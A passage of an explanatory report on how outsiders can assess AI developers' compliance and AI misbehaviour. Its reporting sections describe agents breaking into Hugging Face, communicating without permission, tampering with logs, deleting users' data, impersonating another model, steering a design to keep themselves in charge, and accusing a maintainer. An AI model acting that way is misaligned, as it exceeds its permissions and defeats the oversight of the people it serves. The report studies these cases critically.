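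If the group finds no passage that matches a promise, it should write "not found" rather than "not done", since the developer may have done the work without publishing it. The group should then ask the developer. Gallagher's group, the Midas Project, asked Google in February 2026 after the company updated Deep Think, a version of Gemini 3 built for hard problems. The update scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, and Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When Midas asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had run further safety evaluations. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Midas now suspects that Deep Think had been running on that model from the start. It can't prove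 this, but it has two statements from Google that a regulator could compare with the company's records.

Developers edit their web pages, so the group should save a dated copy of everything it cites. It should also submit each page to a public web archive, because a date from a third party is harder to dispute. News reports change too. Fortune published a story about the Midas Project's allegation against OpenAI, then revised it the same day and changed the headline to make clear that OpenAI disputed the claim.

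### The missing safeguard for GPT-5.3-Codex

That allegation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released on 5 February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity, the lower of the two danger levels in its safety framework. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had left out a safeguard the framework requires at that level, and had therefore broken SB 53.

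Anyone can repeat the comparison with two public OpenAI documents, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). The dispute is about misalignment, which here means a model working against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging research.

| Required at High | Described in the system card | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Security controls that meet the High standard | Access controls, hardened infrastructure, limits on outgoing traffic, monitoring | No test results; the passage still refers to the weights of ChatGPT agent, an earlier product |
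| Safeguards against misuse, before release to customers | Training to refuse, automated monitoring, account penalties, identity checks | None obvious; testers got past one layer, but OpenAI judged the remaining risk low enough |
| Safeguards against misalignment, for "large-scale internal deployment" | Monitoring that reviews employees' use of the model after the fact | OpenAI wrote that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on its safeguards |
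| Work on policies and tools for cyberdefence | A programme that gives verified defenders more access | None |

OpenAI wrote in the system card's introduction that treating the model as High meant "activating the associated safeguards". Most readers would take that to mean all the safeguards. The exception comes much later, in a passage on internal deployment, so a group that read only the introduction would have missed it.

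OpenAI replied that the framework requires the misalignment safeguards only if a model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. In the system card, it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the model had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests and that internal experts agreed. But OpenAI had conceded that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy.

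The framework's wording favours the Midas Project's reading. The phrase "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy appears in the column that describes risks, not the one that lists safeguards. A separate table gives OpenAI some support, because it treats long-range autonomy as a reason to require a misalignment report for any model at High. However, if High cyber ability triggered the safeguards only when combined with long-range autonomy, the line about misalignment in the cybersecurity row would add very little. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis from 2025, also concluded that High cyber ability "probably" triggers these safeguards. That conclusion carries extra weight because it predates the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

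OpenAI also had time to fix the wording. It was already planning in December 2025 as though each new model could reach High, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

It is less certain that OpenAI broke the law. The disputed line covers only large-scale internal deployment, and the card does not give the number of employees who used the model. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the model as High without concluding that it had reached that level. A court might also have to decide whether SB 53 holds a company to the natural meaning of its framework or to the meaning the company says it intended. Outsiders cannot resolve the factual questions, but a regulator could start by asking OpenAI for its internal usage figures.

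The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In July, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models…*, reported that the models had apparently worked by themselves for days, and that Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project asked where the safeguards were now. These models were newer, so their autonomy does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability in February, but it makes it hard for OpenAI to use the same excuse for them. OpenAI later described monitoring for its Astra model that covers training and evaluation and can trigger a security response to interrupt risky activity, which goes well beyond reviewing logs afterwards.

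After the hack, the California Department of Justice opened a formal investigation, announced in August, and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state sued on 16 November (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026). OpenAI responded that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

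The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which resembles the Midas Project's argument. But the complaint's introduction is about the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents, and it gives no sign that the February allegation prompted the case. OpenAI had also told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, information that no outsider could have found in a system card. The state complains that even with subpoenas, it received little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

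### Estimating training computation

Outsiders can also use documents to estimate how much computation went into training a model when the developer never published the figure. That amount helps determine which rules apply, with thresholds of 10²⁵ operations in the EU and 10²⁶ in California.

One method estimates training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, each chip's top speed, the share of that speed the developer achieved in practice, and the length of training in seconds. The other uses the model and its data, and multiplies six by the number of parameters and the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. The six is the sum of roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and about four to work out how the parameter should change.

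Both methods work well when the developer publishes the inputs. Meta reported 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens for its largest Llama 3.1 model. Those figures imply 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, matching Meta's own figure. For closed models, outsiders have to piece the inputs together from company announcements, chip orders, electricity permits and satellite photographs of data centres.

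Suppose press reports suggest that the developer of Model M trained it for about three months on about 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Each H100 can perform up to 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at a common level of precision, and large training runs often achieve about 40% of that. The central estimate is

20,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

The group is unsure about every number except the last, which is the number of seconds in a day, and the chip's rated speed.

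| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 15,000 | 20,000 | 25,000 |
| Days of training | 60 | 90 | 120 |
| Share of top speed | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Operations | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | 6.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |

The high estimate is more than five times the low one, but even the low one is over twice the EU threshold. The group can therefore reasonably tell the scientific panel that Model M probably qualifies for the stricter class. It cannot tell California the same thing, because the state's threshold of 10²⁶ lies between the two estimates.

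The error may be larger than the table suggests, because H100s run up to twice as fast at a lower precision that some developers use, and press reports may name the wrong type of chip. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI models, rates its estimates of training computation as accurate to within a factor of about 3, 10 or 30, depending on the evidence. Estimates of the main training run can also be lower than the legal total, because California counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and the European Commission's guidelines count computation used to generate artificial training data.

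Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer's own estimate should be accurate to within 30%. The group can't match that accuracy, but it can publish its inputs and invite the developer to correct them. If the developer refuses, the regulator has a specific question to ask it.

### Judging a model that outsiders cannot query

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview was a leap forward in finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave the model only to selected organisations, which used it to secure their own software under a programme called Project Glasswing. Everyone else had to judge the model almost entirely from documents. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a critic who thought the model sounded overhyped and complained that Anthropic was describing something powerful that others could not evaluate.

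Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) tested Anthropic's claim against public evidence. Epoch gathered scores from about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, using system cards, public leaderboards, government reports and the benchmarks' own papers. It sometimes had to read the numbers off published charts. It combined the scores into one index and compared each model with the straight-line trend since early 2025.

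Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

Epoch also found out why others had judged the two models about equal. Some published scores came from an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, rather than the stronger version that Glasswing members received. Several tests were also too easy to distinguish the models.

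Much of the work was checking whether numbers from different sources meant the same thing. Irregular, a security company, confirmed that its scores for different developers' models were comparable. Another benchmark's designers estimated that models could fully exploit only 60–70% of its flaws, so Epoch treated 65% as a perfect score, and found that any ceiling of 50% or more gave similar results. The UK's AI Security Institute had reported that Mythos Preview completed a difficult simulated attack in three of ten attempts, but Epoch couldn't use this result in the index because the institute had not published an average score.

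Anthropic had claimed that Mythos Preview was better both at finding flaws and at exploiting them. Most of the benchmarks measure the second skill, so to assess the first, Epoch looked at reports of serious flaws in 21 organisations' software. The number reported was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch concluded that the size of the advance in finding flaws was unclear.

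Whether Mythos broke the trend is open to argument. In *Claude Mythos #3*, thezvi thought it did not, given its larger size and the time that had passed, but that the renewed ability to build larger models was itself a break. Both views can be right, because Epoch's index measures how good the model is but not why it improved.

Developers also produced some of the scores themselves, and the interval cannot correct for results they chose not to publish. Government tests provide a partial check. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks, which fits Epoch's result. But the journalist Tom Quinn reported that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. An alert based on this evidence could claim that Mythos Preview was unusually good at exploiting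 known flaws, but not that it could break into a bank or a power grid.

### Comparing companies by their disclosures

An alert might cite comparisons of AI companies, which several organisations publish. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic with a comparatively detailed safety framework and solid tests for scheming, and OpenAI with strong external testing. It also urges Anthropic to restore its commitments to pause development and to replace thresholds described in words with numerical ones.

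The index is good evidence of what a company has published and how its disclosures compare with its competitors'. For example, it can show that a framework has no numerical threshold, which makes a broken promise harder to prove, but not whether staff follow the framework or whether a particular model is dangerous. A developer could do careful work and publish little of it, or write an excellent policy and ignore it. OpenAI earned its credit for external testing in a report dated July 2026, the same month its models escaped from one of its own tests.

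### Leaked documents

Leaked documents may show what a company never meant to disclose, but they are harder to trust. In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which set out what the company's chatbots could say. The rules allowed a chatbot to have romantic or "sensual" conversations with a child, give false medical information, and write arguments that demeaned people because of their race.

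Reuters asked Meta about the document before publishing, and Meta confirmed that it was genuine, which is the best authentication a leak can get. A group that receives a similar file, and has taken legal advice on keeping it, can ask the developer whether specific passages are accurate. It should not send the file itself, because hidden marks or small differences in wording could reveal who leaked it. If the developer won't answer, the group can check the names, dates and technical details against public records, and ask a second person with direct knowledge. A document that gets several unpublished details right is probably genuine, although someone could still have altered one page.

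A genuine document may be only a proposal. Companies write many drafts, including some that set out bad options so that managers can reject them. The group needs to know who approved the document, when it took effect and whether anything has replaced it. The Meta standards were good evidence of company policy because they recorded approval by Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist.

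The standards described outputs that Meta would tolerate, and noted that these were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". They could not show how often chatbots behaved this way with real children. Meta said that the examples were erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, and that it had removed them after Reuters asked about them. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the recorded approvals, but only Meta's internal records could show how the passages got into the standards.

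Corroboration is stronger when it comes from a different kind of evidence. In April 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* had reported test conversations in which Meta's chatbots engaged in sexual role-play, including with accounts registered to minors. Together with the leaked rules, the tests suggested that the behaviour was not just a fault in the software. More articles about the Reuters story would not have corroborated it, because they would all have depended on the same document.

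Outsiders can check for this problem by tracing each report to its origin. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits sued five AI developers over incidents in which models had acted without human control. They cited news reports in footnotes to their opening examples. Two of these reports, from the *New York Times* and the BBC, appeared on the same day in September, so a careful reader would find out whether both relied on the same disclosure before counting them as two sources.

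Officials acted quickly after the Meta leak. Senator Josh Hawley responded to the Reuters report the next day by opening an investigation and demanding every draft and final version of the standards, along with the names of the people responsible for them. Within two weeks, 44 attorneys general had written to warn Meta and other AI companies about harm to children. In September the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Meta, to explain how they tested and monitored chatbots that act as companions. The leak was probably only one cause of the Commission's inquiry, which covered a whole industry already facing lawsuits over harm to teenagers.

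## Observing how a model is used

Published and leaked documents can show what a developer promised or allowed. The university group can learn what a model does in use from what people leave in public. Users share whole conversations or post screenshots of answers that surprised them. They also publish text, images and software that a model made. Criminals leave malicious code on the machines they attack. In July 2026, the security company Sysdig described JADEPUFFER, an operation that used ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. According to Mishcon de Reya, Sysdig considers it the first documented case in which an AI agent carried out such an attack by itself after someone launched it.

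Agents also leave traces on other people's systems, and the people who run those systems may be the first to notice. The Institute for Security and Technology's analysis *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project during UK AISI's July test, and how a human maintainer spotted the attempt and refused the code.

Evidence from real use largely avoids the problem of models recognising that they are being tested. But the group can't choose what it sees, and it can't count the cases that nobody noticed or posted.

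### A search for misbehaviour on X

For *Scheming in the wild* (2026), Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, collected such cases from the social network X. UK AISI funded the project. The researchers counted both scheming and "scheming-related" behaviour, which is covert or contrary to what the user or developer intended, but not necessarily both. An agent that openly disobeys an order therefore qualifies, as does one that hides what it is doing.

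| Stage | What the researchers did | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Searched X for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared chat | 3,391,950 posts |
| Screening | Had a cheap AI model discard irrelevant posts and keep doubtful ones | 183,420 posts |
| Scoring | Had Claude Opus 4.6 score the evidence in each post from 0 to 9, and kept those with at least 5 | 895 posts |
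| Removing duplicates | Grouped posts about the same event, using software and some checks by hand | 698 incidents |

The paper's summary calls the 183,420 posts "transcripts", but many may not contain a transcript. Each post has an image or a chat link and was flagged by a cheap AI model as possibly relevant.

A score of 5 requires a transcript or screenshot that clearly shows something like misbehaviour, and for which a worrying explanation is more likely than an innocent one. An incident can still score 5 if the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or the source is doubtful. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5. A cut-off of 6 would have left 182, and a cut-off of 7 only 30.

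No incident scored 9, and only one scored 8. In that incident, an AI agent offered a change to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. The maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected it, and the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and "gatekeeping". This case is much better supported than most because Shambaugh wrote his own account and the agent's owner later released the agent's instructions, which contained no request for anything like this.

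To test the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of nine AI models. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the experts scored 0.70 with each other, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.77 with their combined rating. The 0.77 may be slightly too high, because the researchers picked the best of the nine models using the same 52 posts. It also shows only that Opus 4.6 reads a post much as an expert would, and a convincing fake would fool an expert who had nothing else to go on.

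People reviewed the incidents with particularly high scores, those that showed behaviour of special interest, and every group of three or more posts. Probably nobody looked closely at most of the 516 incidents that scored 5.

The manual checks mattered because software is poor at identifying which posts describe the same event. It had merged six posts about Claude deleting data, but they described six different users' losses. The researchers also split five posts about Replit, a coding service, into five incidents, which looks like a mistake. By the researchers' own descriptions, one post was a later report of a database deletion already on the list, another was a follow-up to a different case, and a third was a round-up of several companies' failures. A few such errors hardly change a total of 698, but they are a reason not to treat it as exact.

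### Why 0.38% is not a rate of misbehaviour

Dividing 698 incidents by 183,420 posts gives 0.38%. This is a rate per post, so an alert that said AI systems scheme in 0.38% of conversations would be wrong.

The 183,420 posts were selected because they mentioned AI, used an alarming word or something like it, and were flagged by a screening model as possibly relevant. They are therefore not a sample of conversations, and they exclude ordinary ones in which nothing went wrong. The post and incident counts also measure different things, because the researchers removed duplicates only from the incidents. A single case, in which an agent deleted a user's emails, accounts for 112 of the 895 high-scoring posts.

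To calculate a rate, researchers would need to know how many times people used the models, which Shaffer Shane and colleagues say their method cannot provide. If agents misbehave in one session in 10,000, and one such case in 1,000 ends up as a post the search can find, the 698 incidents would come from about 7 billion sessions. If agents instead misbehave in one session in 100, with the same share of cases reported, the incidents would come from about 70 million sessions. The group could not tell from the posts which was true.

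Developers do have these totals. After the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and, IST reports, found six in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. That is a rate of about one run in 23,500, but it covers only Anthropic's tests and is weak evidence of how Claude behaves for customers.

The posts are better evidence that a behaviour can happen at all. They describe an agent that took over another agent's account after losing its own access to a chat service, and one that falsely claimed to have saved a user's files. Researchers had previously documented many such behaviours mainly in experiments. The study found no cases of sandbagging or of a model pretending to share its developer's values during training, but it treats those behaviours as specific to tests and training, so their absence from X is not reassuring.

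The most damaging incidents were often the hardest to attribute to scheming. One agent wiped a hard drive after its user asked it to clear a cache. Another deleted a system that held two and a half years of students' work. An agent that misunderstands an instruction can do as much harm as one that ignores it, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that they often cannot tell from their evidence which of the two happened.

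### What the fivefold rise could mean

The study's most quoted result is that the number of incidents the researchers found rose by a factor of 4.9, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Over the same period, the number of posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of 1.7, from 31,159 to 53,449, and the number that mentioned AI with a negative reaction rose by a factor of 1.3.

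A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The comparison with other posts also makes it unlikely that people were just complaining more about AI in general. Other explanations remain possible, because the number of reported incidents depends on how much people use agents, how often the agents misbehave, and how often someone notices and posts good evidence. If use tripled and people became 63% more likely to post about a given incident, the count would rise 4.9 times with no change in the models' behaviour.

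The use of AI models was certainly changing. OpenClaw, a free program for running AI agents, came out in November 2025, and several new models designed for such work followed. An agent with access to someone's email can delete messages, which a chatbot without that access can't do. Famous cases may also have taught users what to look for and encouraged them to post cases of their own. The paper lists wider use, more capable models, changes in reporting and a greater tendency to misbehave as possible causes, but does not determine which were responsible.

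Later figures make a steady rise look doubtful. The think tank now runs the search continuously as the Loss of Control Observatory. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the Observatory counted over 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly double the June figure. But the original study found 319 in the month to 12 March. Unless the method changed or July's total was far above 300, the count must have fallen sharply between March and June before rising again. The Hugging Face intrusion also happened in July and gave people a new reason to watch their agents and post about them.

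Eastern Eye (2026) reports that software developers posted most of this year's cases and that the observatory thinks it is undercounting. It probably is, because many companies would not let an employee post a transcript, and a less technical user may not realise that something odd has happened. The observatory can use its counts to compare one month with another only if the share of missing cases stays about the same.

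Much of this caution was missing from the news coverage. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm*, an entry in an automatic monitor of AI incidents, lists fifteen articles about the original study, including one headlined "AI Obedience Is Crumbling". The monitor's AI classified fourteen of the articles as reports of actual harm and one as a report of possible future harm, although all fifteen were about the same research. An alert that cited the study, three of the articles and the monitor would list five sources for evidence that came from a single study.

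Collections based on news reports have their own distortions. The AI Incident Database (2026) warned that clusters of cases in its summer round-up do not measure how often harm occurs. The round-up included many cases from Kosovo, partly because an editor had noticed manipulated media around the election there and searched for more.

### How a genuine conversation can mislead

The developer hosts the page behind a link to a shared chat, so a user can't rewrite the model's answers as they could in a screenshot. But a user can still make the conversation appear to prove something it doesn't. Shaffer Shane and colleagues consider these links highly reliable because they "cannot be doctored or faked", which is roughly true, but only of the words on the page.

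Text outside the conversation can shape a chatbot's answers. Many chatbots let users save standing instructions or remember facts from earlier chats, and a shared page may not show either. In one example from the study, Gemini mentioned a user's experience with a software tool because it had stored that information earlier, then planned to hide where the information came from. Someone reading only the visible messages could not have worked out why Gemini mentioned it. A prankster could also save an instruction to act like a machine that resents its owner, ask an innocent question, and share a genuine link to the sinister reply.

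Users can also share answers selectively. Someone who asks the same question fifty times and shares only the worst answer has not faked anything, but readers will not know about the other forty-nine.

Users may even name the wrong model. In one incident, a user asked an agent running on Kimi, a Chinese model, to start Claude Opus. The agent failed, then pretended to be Opus for seven hours. If the user had posted a screenshot during those hours, they would have wrongly attributed Kimi's output to Anthropic's model.

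A model's confessions deserve particular suspicion because models may confess to faults they do not have, as they did in Anthropic's auditing experiments. The evidence for several incidents consists partly of what the model admitted when its user confronted it. One agent, for instance, agreed that "control bias" had led it to recommend a design that would keep it in charge. A log showing that an agent deleted a file is far better evidence than the agent's later explanation of why it did so.

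The paper is more careful in its discussion of authenticity, where it accepts that users may exaggerate or misunderstand what they saw and suggests contacting them for more information. The university group should do this before it relies on any single case. It can ask the user for the full conversation, any saved instructions, the product and version, and logs of what the agent did. It should also try the same request from a new account. Reproducing the behaviour would remove most doubts about the person who posted it, though failing to reproduce it proves little if the behaviour is rare.

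### METR's catalogue of agent incidents

In contrast to the search on X, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists only 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions, and many come from people who could examine the agent's records. METR found 18 in its own tests, took 24 from documents that companies had published, and received two from companies that asked to remain anonymous. It left out tests designed to provoke bad behaviour.

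An AI model graded each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid being caught). Of the 44 cases, 25 involved both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every case.

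That finding is useful, but it partly results from the method, because an agent that successfully erased the evidence would probably not appear in a catalogue of documented incidents. METR says it can't rule out much more severe cases that companies missed or did not report.

Like the posts, the catalogue is a poor basis for comparing companies. Of the 24 cases from published documents, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic may describe its models' misbehaviour in more detail than its competitors do. An alert that used these numbers to call Claude the most dangerous model would punish a developer for being open. The cases from METR's own tests also don't show how often models cheat, because METR picked the most interesting of the more than 100 cheating solutions it found.

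The Decoder reports that METR has since asked companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers doing or at least reviewing the work. For now, outside scientists mostly learn of incidents when a company publishes them or when someone outside the company finds an agent on their computers.

### The Hugging Face intrusion, seen from outside

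In July 2026, OpenAI's agents turned up on Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's later account lets readers compare what people inside and outside the company knew at each point.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents communicating and using the internet without permission | Some OpenAI staff |
| 5 July | OpenAI opened a security investigation after an outage, but the leaders responsible did not grasp how the agents were behaving | OpenAI |
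| 10–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nobody, at first |
| Week of 13 July | Hugging Face detected the intrusion | Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it | The public |
| 19–20 July | A security alert led OpenAI to its agents, and a day later to the link with Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible | The public |
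| 26 August | OpenAI published a full report, and outside researchers published theirs | The public |

The dates in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) show that about seven weeks passed between the first signs inside the company and the first public disclosure, which came from the victim, Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its original announcement that its own security team had discovered the activity internally, but the team did so three days after Hugging Face had disclosed it publicly.

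No test of a public model would have revealed any of this, because the main cause was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that an AI system that detects unusual activity alerted the company, which then used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 actions from its own records. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, so it switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines. Outside scientists who study malicious code may run into the same problem.

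The records did not show whose model it was. Hugging Face wrote that it did not know whether the attacker had used a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or a downloadable model without any. Both guesses were reasonable but wrong. An alert to regulators on 17 July about criminals using downloadable models would have pointed them at the wrong people. It would have been more useful to describe the attack and ask every major developer to check whether its agents had been running at the time. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July, so asking might have saved three days.

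Public information about the attack stayed incomplete for weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that by 24 July neither company had given the attack's exact date, and AI executives were pressing OpenAI for details. Hugging Face then published a 23-page report, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its first announcement (Fortune, 2026). One of those points disclosed that the models had also got into four accounts on four other services. Outsiders could not have learned this from Hugging Face's report.

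Officials acted before they had all the facts. IST reports that by 6 August a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives had asked OpenAI for a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general had told it to preserve its records. The EU's AI Office also sent the company questions. IST listed what outsiders still needed to know, including who else had been affected and what instructions the models had received.

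METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes how OpenAI let two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, work at its offices for a total of six days. OpenAI could redact their report, though they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted otherwise. OpenAI also limited the investigation to 7 to 13 July, which left out both the warning signs in May and the agents' later activity inside OpenAI's own network.

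Even six days was enough to overturn the assumption that only one or two agents were responsible. The review found that roughly 700 had directly attacked Hugging Face, and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files (Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026)). The agents had also tried to tamper with logs as part of trying to cheat on the test, so investigators could not trust every record. On the day the reports came out, Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not disclosed some things.

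### What the UN panel concluded

On 21 September the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its brief on the intrusion. Researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a goal its developers did not intend, the ability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allowed it to. The panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, said that all three conditions had now occurred together in a real system.

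The panel's immediate lesson was that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity and that safeguards were not keeping up with what models can do. It was more worried that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they are doing. It therefore concluded that stopping this intrusion did not guarantee that people could control more capable agents. It also suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, because a failure in one company could spread across borders.

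Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery about models. They argue that this draws attention away from corporate liability, a familiar and well-tested remedy.

They have a point about emphasis, but the two explanations are compatible. Agents did things that nobody had told them to do, and OpenAI, which had seen warning signs in May, was still running them in July. The panel's own summary mentions both kinds of failure. Outside scientists can make the case about oversight from OpenAI's published dates, which a regulator can check quickly. To show what training did to the agents, they would need training records and written reasoning that OpenAI holds and has published only in selected extracts.

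## Outsiders who triggered reviews of drugs and cars

Regulators have handled few outside alerts about AI models, but they have decades of experience with warnings about drugs and cars. University researchers who tested Volkswagen's diesel cars in 2013 were right. A small pharmacy's warning about ranitidine, a heartburn drug, led to the drug's withdrawal even though the pharmacy's most alarming measurement was wrong. In 2007, two outsiders linked rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug, to heart attacks, and scientists still disagree about the link.

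### Volkswagen's diesel cars

In 2012 the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, wanted to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could be clean. Diesels in Europe were emitting far more nitrogen oxides on the road than in official tests. American limits were stricter, so the ICCT expected European diesels sold in the United States to do better and commissioned road tests of them. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) recall in *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* that their team at West Virginia University proposed a budget of about $194,000 for the tests and received about $69,000.

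The team did not need Volkswagen's permission or software to run its tests. According to Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, in the spring of 2013 the team fitted a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5 with portable instruments and drove each car through Californian cities, along highways, and up and down a mountain road. It also drove the Passat nearly 4,000 km, from Los Angeles to Seattle and back.

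Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, reported that the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road, and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The BMW stayed at or below the limit except on the mountain road, where it emitted about ten times the limit. Yet both Volkswagens passed the official test at a laboratory run by the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air-pollution regulator, where the Jetta emitted about half the permitted amount and the Passat just over a third.

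The researchers had checked several innocent explanations. None of the cars showed a fault code, and the team had compared its portable instruments with CARB's own. The engines were warm during the road tests, which should have reduced emissions. The BMW showed that a diesel could meet the limit in ordinary driving.

Thompson and colleagues still accused nobody of cheating. They called the cars Vehicles A, B and C, and warned that their conclusions applied only to those three. They had found a large discrepancy but could not tell what caused it.

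CARB and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had the power to find out the cause. For about a year after the report appeared in May 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions. It announced a voluntary recall in December, but when CARB tested repaired cars, their emissions had barely improved. The agencies then said they would not certify Volkswagen's 2016 diesels until the company explained the results. On 3 September 2015, its engineers admitted that the cars contained a "defeat device", software that turned the emission controls fully on when it detected an official test.

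The EPA issued its notice of violation on 18 September, 16 months after the final report. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, about 590,000 cars in the United States were affected, and some emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, plus $1.5 billion to settle civil claims.

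CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* credits the outside researchers with raising the questions that led to the investigation. CAFEE (2019), the university's engine research centre, credits CARB with having "carried the torch" and says that luck played a major role. The team had planned to work in West Virginia and Florida, but moved to California because suitable cars were easier to find there. It added CARB's laboratory to the plan only after that decision, and the official test results from the laboratory made the road results so suspicious.

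### Rosiglitazone

SmithKline Beecham began selling rosiglitazone as Avandia in 1999 and became part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) the following year. By 2006, annual sales had reached about $3.3 billion. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the drug because it lowered blood sugar, and the early trials were too small to show whether it affected the risk of heart attacks.

Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski of the Cleveland Clinic had no access to GSK's patient records, but they were able to study its drug Avandia because of a lawsuit about another GSK drug, the antidepressant Paxil. New York's attorney general had accused GSK of withholding unfavourable Paxil results, and in 2004 GSK settled by agreeing to post its clinical trial results online. The first batch covered 65 trials of Avandia, according to KFF Health News' *GlaxoSmithKline To Begin Posting Clinical Trial Results Online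 Today*.

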